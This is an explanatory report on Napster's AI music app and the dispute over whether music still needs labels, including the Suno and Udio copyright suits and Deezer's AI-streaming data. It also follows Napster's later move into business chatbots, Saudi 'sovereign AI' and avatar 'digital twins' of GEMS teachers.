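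Napster does not appear to have announced a certificate for its music models or named the companies that supply them. Acunto's article, the Rolling Stone interview, Napster's launch press release and the app's store page name no suppliers. Without a name, outsiders cannot look up a certificate, ask a label whether it licensed its recordings to the supplier, or find out whether musicians have sued the supplier. They also cannot tell whether the model that made songs at the launch met the promised standard, or whether Napster planned to switch to one that did.

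The EU's AI Act might eventually help people find out what the music models learned from. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* explains. But it is unclear whether a model that makes only music counts as general-purpose, and people would still need to know which model Napster uses.

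The songs provide little evidence about the music models' training data. A close copy of an existing recording would suggest that a model had trained on it, but the absence of such copies would not prove that the training data was used with permission. The words "Massive Attack" in "Bristol Nights" do not show that the music model trained on the band's records, because the reviewer typed the name himself and Gemini presumably wrote the lyrics. Napster's promise does not cover Gemini, which may have been trained on text used without permission even if the music models were trained only on music used with permission.

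If a generated song infringed someone's copyright, the May 2025 terms could make the user pay. US users agree to cover the company's losses from claims arising from their activities on its services. The company generally limits its liability to what a user paid in the previous six months, or $114 for someone paying $19 a month. A company confident in its models could offer to protect users against such claims, as Adobe does for some business customers of its image generator.

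## Does music still need the labels?

In January 2026, Rolling Stone asked John Acunto whether Napster would pay the major labels the royalties it owed them. He said, in part, "We don't think that the future of music involves the labels anymore." The interview, as republished by Rolling Stone India, identifies Acunto as chief executive and Edo Segal as chief technology officer. MusicRadar quoted that line and the rest of Acunto's attack on the labels but credited them to Segal, whom it called the chief executive. Segal's own comments in the interview were about making songs with AI characters.

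### Acunto's case against the labels

Sony was suing Acunto's company at the time, which gave him a reason to dismiss the labels, but his argument still deserves an answer. Labels once controlled how music reached the public, through radio and shelf space in chains such as Target. Acunto said TikTok and Instagram now get music to the public much better, and anyone can post a song there. If he is right, an artist who signs with a label gives up control of the music and its audience data for promotion that is available elsewhere at little cost.

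He also objected to advances, the money a label pays an artist up front, because "you gotta pay back" the sum. The usual contract is less harsh than he suggests. A label normally recovers an advance from the artist's royalties, and an artist whose record flops does not have to repay the rest. Acunto still has a point, because the artist may go years without a royalty payment while the label is already earning money from the record.

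Rolling Stone then asked how Napster could compete with Suno and Udio once the labels put their weight behind those services. Acunto called licensing from labels "a very IBM move". He argued that such deals let the majors work out how to own what people make with AI, and the data that goes with it, whereas Napster wanted users to own both. (The company's 2025 terms did not give them that.)

TikTok is an awkward example for him because it depends on labels for much of its music. Universal pulled its catalogue from the app in 2024 over AI demands, according to *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (Boles, 2026). TikTok may have replaced radio as the place where people discover songs, but, like radio stations, it does not own the songs.

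### What Warner says a label does

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive and a former YouTube executive, accepts part of this argument. In a Semafor podcast interview, *Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl on AI, streaming power* (2026), he said labels had become less valuable as distributors, since anyone can now upload a song to YouTube or get it onto Spotify. But he added that "in the world where anyone can publish, no one can be heard". He thinks a label's main job is now to get artists noticed in many countries at once, and to do it repeatedly. Warner also rents its distribution system and its contracts with streaming services to independent artists and labels.

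Kyncl explained that streaming revenue arrives more slowly than CD revenue but continues for much longer. Someone therefore has to pay for recording and promotion up front and wait years to earn the money back. Labels can fill this role, which Acunto did not discuss and Instagram does not offer to take on.

The labels' old recordings also give them power. About 70 percent of Warner's revenue comes from streaming, and Kyncl said that young listeners have taken up songs from before they were born, such as Fleetwood Mac's. A streaming service that lost a major's catalogue would lose decades of music that its subscribers expect. Kyncl compared the threat of withdrawing a catalogue to nuclear weapons, which are nice to have but nobody should use. Even if every new artist stayed independent from tomorrow, streaming services would still need the majors for a long time.

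Kyncl was defending his own business. He named many stars signed to Warner but gave no figures comparing signed artists with similar unsigned ones, so it is hard to tell how many of those stars would have done well without a label.

### Making music without labels

Acunto's line could mean that people can make music without labels, that they can find listeners without them, or that an AI music company can prosper without them. The first claim has by far the strongest evidence, and it was true before AI, when plenty of people already recorded at home with software such as Apple's GarageBand. The Napster app reduced the work to typing a request and waiting a few seconds.

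People who make AI songs may not need labels, but the companies that train the models have relied heavily on label recordings. In its answer to a lawsuit from Universal and Sony, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with the download tool YT-DLP. *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises the filing.

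Suno replaced those models on 9 September 2026 with a new set called v6. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company had trained v6 from scratch, without any data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). The training data included music licensed from partners, and Suno names Warner, BMG and Believe, all in the recorded music business. Suno also used data on its users' preferences, which it can record because the service makes two versions of each song.

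If Brody is right, a leading music model can do without two of the three major labels, though not without labels altogether. Universal and Sony dispute his account, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

A developer could avoid labels completely by commissioning its own recordings, as SOUNDRAW says it does for background music. It is less clear whether this would produce enough material for a service that has to generate convincing vocals in every genre.

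### Finding listeners without labels

The streaming service Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated songs and publishes the results. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. Yet AI tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of listening on the service.

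Even that figure overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads many songs, has software play them repeatedly, and collects the royalties. If the 85 percent figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on Deezer.

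Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so few people come across them by chance. These figures therefore do not show that listeners have heard 90,000 songs a day and rejected nearly all of them. Many of the uploaders are fraudsters who never wanted an audience. Any new song also competes with all earlier recorded music, and Deezer gives no comparable figure for new songs by unsigned human musicians. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to present AI uploads as a serious problem.

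The lawsuits may yield better evidence. According to Boles, Apple has given Suno and the labels a spreadsheet of tracks it identified as Suno's, with play counts. Universal and Sony have also asked a court to make DistroKid, which uploads independent musicians' songs to streaming services, reveal how many AI songs it handles (Houghton, 2026, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*). None of these numbers appear to be public yet.

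AI songs can reach people who did not look for them. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, among 9,000 people surveyed in eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two groups are different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but many people probably have AI songs without knowing it.

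Listeners are also bad at telling AI songs from human ones. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97 percent failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, someone guessing at random would have passed one time in eight, so the participants did worse than chance. The AI songs may have been unusually convincing, or the human one unusually bland. With only three songs, the result is weak evidence about AI music in general.

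Getting one song into someone's playlist is much easier than winning fans. Kyncl told Semafor that almost anyone can get lucky with one viral hit, and that AI songs had occasionally charted but their makers hadn't repeated the success. He thinks this is because fans follow a person as well as the songs, and touring proves the person is real, though he added that anything he said about AI might be out of date in six months. Napster's AI artists have names, faces and podcasts, apparently to give fans someone to follow, but they cannot tour in the ordinary sense.

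So people can get a song onto Spotify without a label, and occasionally it reaches a very large audience. Building a lasting audience that way is harder. The evidence does not show how often unsigned musicians manage it, or how much a label would improve their chances. Publishing a song inside the Napster app helps very little, because the app's audience appears to be tiny.

### Running an AI music company without labels

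Suno is the best example for Acunto's side. It became the leading AI music service before any major label had licensed it, and its users do not seem to have minded. Kyncl said he made a deal because, if the labels destroyed Suno, its users might move to an unlicensed open-source model that the labels could not reach. He had seen something similar at YouTube, which faced a series of copyright suits in its early years and turned them into licensing deals.

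Suno's growth also brought it a large number of lawsuits. By early December 2026, the three majors stood as follows with Suno and Udio:

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | Settled its lawsuit in November 2025 and licensed its music | Has a deal |
| Universal | Suing over 560 recordings since June 2024, and over 60,202 more since September 2026 | Has a deal |
| Sony | Suing alongside Universal in both cases | Suing in New York, with a second case over about 30,000 recordings |

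Suno could owe at most $84 million in statutory damages for the 560 recordings in the first case against it, at $150,000 each. The second case raises the maximum by just over $9 billion. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains that the labels filed separately because the judge said the additional recordings belonged in a parallel case. A court is very unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but even a small fraction of $9 billion could ruin a young company.

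Suno says that training its models was fair use. On 30 October it asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on that question in the first. The ruling could take a while, because he has given both sides until 22 June 2027 to request a decision without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The labels have also added a claim that Suno broke through YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno might be liable for that even if the training was fair use, since US law treats breaking a digital lock as a separate offence from copying.

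One of the main questions in a fair use case is whether the copying harms the market for the originals. The labels argue that AI songs dilute their royalties. If a label normally gets $1.65 million a month from a streaming service, and AI songs took 2 percent of all plays, evenly from everyone, its payment would fall by $33,000. If the service refused to pay for fraudulent plays, as Deezer does, and 85 percent of the AI plays were fraudulent, the loss would be only about $5,000.

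Suno argues that even this overstates the harm. It says the labels' contracts with streaming services guarantee the labels minimum payments and keep AI songs from sharing in the royalties. Universal's Michael Nash helped both sides when he told investors in March that the company's agreements had "anti-AI dilution provisions" but that it had seen no sign of a material revenue problem. But Apple says it does not currently exclude AI songs from its royalty pool, Boles reports.

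On current numbers, Suno's argument about dilution seems stronger than the labels'. But the labels can also argue that a developer who trains on recordings without paying deprives their owners of a fee, because companies now pay for training music. Warner, BMG and Believe have all licensed music to Suno. The court used similar reasoning when it ruled against the original Napster in 2001, protecting the labels' plans to sell downloads even though the evidence of lost CD sales was mixed.

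Suno also accuses the majors of misusing their copyrights by threatening to withhold their catalogues unless streaming services restrict AI music. To support this claim, it wants Apple to testify about its talks with Universal and Sony, and about whether it has ever considered running Apple Music without them. A magistrate judge was due to hear Apple's objection on 1 December, but no outcome appears to have been reported. If Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, found that it could not manage without the majors, this would support Acunto's view that they have too much control, but it would also suggest that he was wrong to call them dead.

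Udio has made deals with more of the major labels than Suno has. Sony is the only major label still without an agreement with Udio, according to *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (Moon, 2026). A judge in New York refused to let Sony add thousands of recordings to its existing case, and Sony then filed a second suit there, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The second suit covers 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*.

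An agreement with all three major labels would not have protected Suno from lawsuits by other rights holders. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich in July 2026. Its Danish and Canadian counterparts, Koda and SOCAN, have also sued. The publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion and does not intend to settle, Music Business Worldwide reports. The music company Reservoir sued in October over songs by Joni Mitchell, Johnny Cash and Madonna (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026). Companies that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued in November (Chen, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, 2026).

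Suno's changes after it began signing licences give some support to Acunto's warning about control. Suno limited how many songs subscribers can download each month, promised to add watermarks and fingerprinting, and stopped telling paying users that they own their songs. It may have had other reasons for some of these changes, but its users lost some freedom.

### Spotify's remix tool

Spotify is taking a different approach by starting from songs people already know. It plans to launch an AI tool in the first quarter of 2027 that lets paying subscribers make their own versions of them. Someone could turn a folk song into a dance track, or hear it as if another artist were singing it. The company is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers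 and remixes tool* (2026). Neither the date nor the price is final.

Universal signed up first, in May 2026. Merlin, Kobalt and Believe followed, while Sony and Warner were still negotiating at the end of October. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in August that "we do not need a deal with all the majors". This is a much smaller claim than Acunto's, since Spotify already had a deal with Universal by then.

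Warner and Universal are both willing to license music to AI companies, but they disagree about which products are safe. Warner has licensed Suno but not Spotify's tool, while Universal has done the reverse and also has a deal with Udio. Kyncl sees AI as a way to charge people for creating music as well as hearing it, which would help address his complaint that music subscriptions are too cheap compared with video.

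Some financial analysts share Acunto's doubts about the labels. Citi's *AI May Turn Consumers From Passive Listeners to Content Creators* (2026), published five days before the Napster app came out, concluded that AI's risks for labels would outweigh its benefits if the technology went unchecked. The analysts noted that artists, streaming services and listeners could all use AI tools, but they could think of few ways for labels to use them.

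However, they expected the benefits to go mainly to established streaming services such as Spotify, which they thought would lose very little business to new AI-focused rivals. Napster was about to launch such a rival, so labels could become much weaker without Napster gaining anything.

No company discussed here has yet shown that it can run a large, profitable AI music service without any labels. Suno came closest, and it may have to pay for doing so. A company can probably do without the major labels, though, if it makes background music or licenses from independent labels, as ElevenLabs did through its deal with Merlin.

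Napster plans to license "ethically trained" models from other companies. If those companies pay labels for training data, part of what Napster pays them will go to the labels, even if Acunto never has to deal with a label directly.

### What artists object to

Musicians sometimes direct their objections to AI music at the labels too. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (June 2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, had sued Warner and Universal over the money from their settlements with AI firms. The lawsuit is better evidence for Acunto's view of labels than anything he told Rolling Stone. A label may have the right to license a recording it owns, but that does not guarantee the people who played on it a fair share of the money, or any share.

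Other musicians object to AI companies using their identities. In September 2026 Jason Isbell, an American singer-songwriter, and three other musicians brought a proposed class action accusing Suno of making money from their names and likenesses without permission. The Chicks and 15 others have since joined, and the judge has refused to dismiss the case, according to Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. The refusal means only that the case can continue. But the case shows why a label's licence may not be enough, since the rights to a singer's name and voice are separate from the copyright in a recording.

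The usual answer is to let artists choose. Kyncl says they should be able to opt in, and that avoiding AI entirely is a reasonable personal decision. Spotify's tool will include only artists who have agreed to take part, even if their label has licensed its catalogue. The Financial Times was told that current stars have been harder to persuade than some veteran acts. This may be because they need the money less or care more about how their new songs sound.

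Söderström's answer to the older acts is that plays of a fan's remix would count towards the original song and earn royalties for its artist, so a musician from the 1980s could benefit from thousands of fans making new versions. This could work well for people with famous songs, but it offers very little to an unknown songwriter whose work nobody wants to remix yet, or to a composer who makes a living from music for adverts.

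Those people also have the most to fear from cheap AI music. A study for CISAC, which represents songwriters' collecting societies, estimated that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. That looks high next to Deezer's figure of 1 to 3 percent of streams, but the damage could be greater outside streaming, where a business that needs thirty seconds of cheerful guitar can use AI without needing listeners to become fans. The estimate can't settle the question, because it is a forecast and CISAC's members have an interest in a high number.

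Some artists object to AI on principle. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, said, "I would never use AI in any of my music," and called this a "hard line". Many listeners accept some uses of AI. Wendel reports that in the November 2026 survey, 45 percent accepted its use to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 percent thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement. Attitudes also vary by country. In Brazil, 61 percent thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 37 percent in the United States, where the figure had fallen by 17 points in a year.

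The survey suggests that the Napster app has a problem unrelated to labels. In its main feature, the AI artist creates most of a full track, and more than half of respondents would not accept that use of AI from a favourite artist. They might be more forgiving about songs they make for themselves, since a birthday song for a friend doesn't have to meet the standards of a professional album. That would give the app a purpose, but it would compete more with other leisure activities than with Universal or Sony.

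## What the company did after the launch, February to December 2026

On 4 February 2026, a week after the music app came out, Napster and the software company Solgari announced that they would use Napster's video chatbots for customer service. The chatbots would work inside Microsoft Teams and Dynamics 365 and transfer people to human staff when necessary. Solgari intended them for organisations that receive many enquiries, such as public services, university admissions offices and healthcare providers.

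Acunto had hinted at this direction in January. When Rolling Stone asked how much of the company's effort would go into music, he called music "a big part because it's a part of our culture" but gave no figure. He also accepted that "a lot of our products aren't music products", Rolling Stone India reported. In his Fortune article six days before the launch, he called Napster an AI company that was "democratizing access to expertise" and did not mention the music app.

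### Chatbots for businesses

Napster showed Station, a kiosk with a talking concierge on its screen, at the CES electronics fair in January. Hotel guests and shoppers can ask it questions aloud instead of queuing for staff. Acunto told Rolling Stone that the company had won awards at CES, but the awards were for Napster View, its $99 laptop display.

The software behind these products probably matters more to the business than the hardware. Napster offers it to other companies' programmers as the Companion API (an API is a set of commands that lets one program use another). According to Touchcast's listing on Microsoft's online marketplace, *Napster Companion API*, customers connect an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, choose a face and a personality, and link the chatbot to tools that can, for example, look up a caller's account or create a support ticket. The same character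 can then appear on a website, answer the phone and remember past conversations.

Microsoft helped Napster build the version for Azure, its cloud service, and the two companies manage it together. Customers pay for it through their Microsoft bill. This arrangement suits a company short of money, because the customer supplies the expensive AI model and Microsoft helps Napster reach other businesses. It also makes Napster fairly easy to replace, because a customer who already has the OpenAI model is buying only a face, a memory and some connecting software.

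Napster's most detailed claims are about Jack, a character that helps people buy tickets for Formula 1's Belgian Grand Prix. They appear in Fast Company's *Meet Jack* (2026), the notice for a September event that Formula 1 and Napster hosted. According to the hosts, Jack handled nearly 15,000 sessions in 21 languages in its first month. They also said it resolved more than 11,000 queries in under two minutes each, compared with six to eight minutes for a human agent, and saved about 1,025 hours.

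That saving is about 5.6 minutes per query, roughly the difference between the two times. The calculation therefore seems to assume that a person would otherwise have answered every query, though some fans would have found the answer on the website or given up. Even if the figure is accurate, 1,025 hours is a month's work for six or seven full-time staff. The hosts also mentioned a gain of $250,000, but they called it "anticipated", so it was a forecast.

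### Saudi Arabia

Napster had started looking for business in the Gulf before it launched the music app. On 19 November 2025, it announced a memorandum of understanding to develop AI applications with Takamol Holding, a Saudi company that works on the country's labour market (Napster, 2025). Such a memorandum usually records an intention and doesn't commit either side to buy anything. The day after the announcement, Acunto told shareholders that he no longer expected to receive the $3.36 billion.

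In January 2026 Napster signed a master service agreement with the computer maker Lenovo to host its software on computers in the region. Such agreements normally set the terms for future orders. On 30 July, Napster (2026) announced that DETASAD, a Saudi data-centre company, was joining them.

The three companies are selling what they call sovereign AI, in which the models, the data and the computers all stay inside the country. A Saudi ministry could use a chatbot without sending citizens' records to a data centre abroad. DETASAD and Lenovo provide the data centres, networks and security. Lenovo also works out what each customer needs and helps build trial versions. Napster licenses its software, connects it to its partners' systems and trains users. The companies plan to start with Saudi government bodies and large businesses, including in defence and education, and later expand to neighbouring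 Gulf states.

It is unclear which language model the Saudi version uses, and Napster did not name one in its July announcement. Napster's standard product connects to an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, but a sovereign version needs a model that runs inside Saudi Arabia. Nourah Information Technology Company may supply it, since it has worked with Napster on "Arabic-native intelligence", but this is a guess.

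On 7 September Napster announced that it had set up a legal entity in Saudi Arabia, which lets it sign contracts under Saudi law and hire staff there. "You cannot serve a market like Saudi Arabia from the outside," Acunto said in AstroLabs' press release, *Napster Incorporates in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AstroLabs, which helps foreign businesses move into the Gulf, has supported more than 1,000 expansions into Saudi Arabia, so incorporating there is weak evidence of demand for Napster's products. Napster referred to existing Saudi clients but did not name any, and it gave no contract values in either the July or the September announcement.

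Tedium's *WTF Is Up With Napster's AI Pivot?* (2026) suggests that the Saudi market might explain the company's turn towards "digital twins", chatbots modelled on real people. The dates only partly support this, because the company began selling talking video agents in May 2025, six months before the Takamol agreement. Its main project for digital twins is in Dubai, not Saudi Arabia.

### Digital twins of teachers

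Napster's Dubai project is with GEMS Education, the largest private school group in the UAE. In September 2026, the two companies announced that they would make AI avatars of GEMS teachers, which pupils could talk to in several languages outside school hours, according to *UAE's GEMS Education to roll out AI avatars of teachers* (Saseendran, 2026).

In *Napster Is Now Making AI-Powered ‘Digital Twins’ of Teachers*, Ziv Navoth, Napster's chief product officer, told Gil (2026) that a teacher has "thirty kids and four minutes after the bell" for those who did not understand the lesson. He said a tutor built on her material could help them at nine in the evening.

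Napster has not explained exactly how it will build the twins. If a chemistry teacher hands over her notes, slides and worksheets and the school approves them, Napster probably won't train a new language model on them, since it advertises another Napster product, the Companion API, as needing "no retraining". Such chatbots usually use retrieval, which leaves the language model unchanged. Software cuts the teacher's material into short passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

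When a pupil asks why ice floats, the software converts the question into numbers too and finds the passages closest to it. It sends those passages to the language model along with the question and a description of the teacher's manner. The model uses the passages to write or speak an answer, and the avatar's face moves with the words. Staff can review transcripts and improve the material, a feature Touchcast advertises for its chatbots in general.

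Segal told Fast Company in 2025 that Napster had used OpenAI's and Google's models to create a "large persona model" trained on 30 psychometric characteristics, the Daily Dot reported. These are personality traits that psychologists measure with questionnaires, such as how outgoing someone is. It is unclear whether the GEMS twins will use this model or how closely they will resemble their teachers.

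Retrieval makes the answers more likely to match what the teacher taught, but does not guarantee it. If her notes don't cover the question, or the search picks the wrong passage, the language model may fall back on its general knowledge and get the answer wrong. Pupils might be less likely to doubt a mistake that comes from an avatar of their own teacher. GEMS promises safety measures and says staff will be able to step in, though few teachers will be watching in the evening. The twins are for schoolchildren, even though Napster restricts its own app to adults.

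The first tests will take place at the GEMS School of Research and Innovation, where teachers and pupils will help design the chatbots. Napster is contributing designers, developers and product managers, and an existing system, Napster Learn, which gives students course materials and mentoring at any hour. Napster Learn may be based on Mentor, a staff-training product that came with Touchcast, but this is a guess. ETCentric's *Infinite Reality Rebrands as Napster and Launches Agentic AI* quotes a description of Mentor as "a complete AI learning and development department".

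The companies want a working version before the end of 2026 and then plan to extend it to GEMS schools in the Middle East and beyond. To assess whether the twins improve learning, they will track how much pupils use them. Usage alone would be a poor measure, because a pupil who has the twin do all their homework also uses it a lot. Comparing test results in similar classes with and without twins would be much more informative.

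GEMS says the twins will extend teachers' reach, not replace them. Navoth called replacing teachers "a race to the bottom" and said Napster had no plans to do it. But GEMS decides how many teachers it employs. It is planning a programme for 2027 called GR8 School, in which pupils will learn through an interactive platform and teachers, renamed "human mentors", will step in when needed, according to Tes' *GEMS plans AI-led learning in schools from 2027* (2026). Napster is not known to be involved, but the plan suggests GEMS is open to giving teachers a smaller role in lessons.

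The companies do not appear to have said whether GEMS teachers will own and earn money from their twins, as Acunto promised the creators of Companions, or who keeps a twin when its teacher takes a job elsewhere.

### What became of the music app

Napster was still selling plans for the music app in May 2026, and later added text chat. But by late summer, music had become much less visible in the company's marketing. In February, FOSS Force found song-making on the website alongside the therapists and business advisers. In August, the home page showed a looping video of AI-generated people in conversation, and Loynds concluded that the new Napster "isn't even about music".

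Loynds also noticed Warner Bros. among the brands Napster listed as trusting it. Warner Bros., the film studio, has been separate from Warner's record labels since 2004, so its logo doesn't show that Napster had resolved its conflict with a major label.

Napster's standard description of itself also changed. At the end of the July press release about Saudi Arabia, the company still said its latest platform "turns passive consumers into active creators", similar to how it had promoted the music app. By September, the description mentioned music only in connection with 1999 and referred to agents that "engage employees and customers where they already work". Companies adapt these descriptions for different audiences, so the new wording proves little by itself. But Gil, writing in September, also left out the AI music app, moving directly from the end of streaming to customer service, ticket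 sales and teaching.

The projects Napster was promoting with Microsoft, Formula 1, GEMS and its Saudi partners had nothing to do with making songs, so Acunto's remark that "a lot" of the products were not music products had become an understatement. This does not mean that Napster closed the app, but it is unclear how many people were still using it by the end of the year.

Napster could reuse much of what it had built for the music app. Jack works much like Nina Jenkins, the AI artist that made "Bristol Nights", except that Nina is connected to software that makes songs and Jack to information about race tickets. If the music app failed, Napster could still sell its characters for other uses.

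### How the company pays its bills

Rolling Stone asked Acunto in January whether Napster was solvent without additional investment. "We aren't making any public comments on that," he replied, and said the company was "very much active" and continuing with its business plan. Napster is private and does not have to publish its accounts, and its sources of funding since January are unclear.

The music app probably covered little of the company's costs. If AppGoblin's estimate is right, the app's monthly Android revenue would not cover the salary of one engineer earning $150,000 a year. Sales on Apple devices would help, but they would have to be many times larger than Android revenue to cover 50 such engineers, who would cost $625,000 a month.

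Business customers could bring in much more, though Napster has not published figures for them either. The fraud case against Charles Cole is unlikely to bring in much, and the royalty claims from Sony and SoundExchange could cost Napster millions.

The company was nevertheless taking on new costs in September 2026, with Acunto still in charge. It had a chief executive for the Middle East and North Africa and a general manager for Saudi Arabia, and said it was hiring Saudi engineers. Its partners provide the data centres, which should make the expansion cheaper. These costs suggest that Napster still had some money, but its acquisitions in 2025 had already shown that its spending is a poor guide to its finances.
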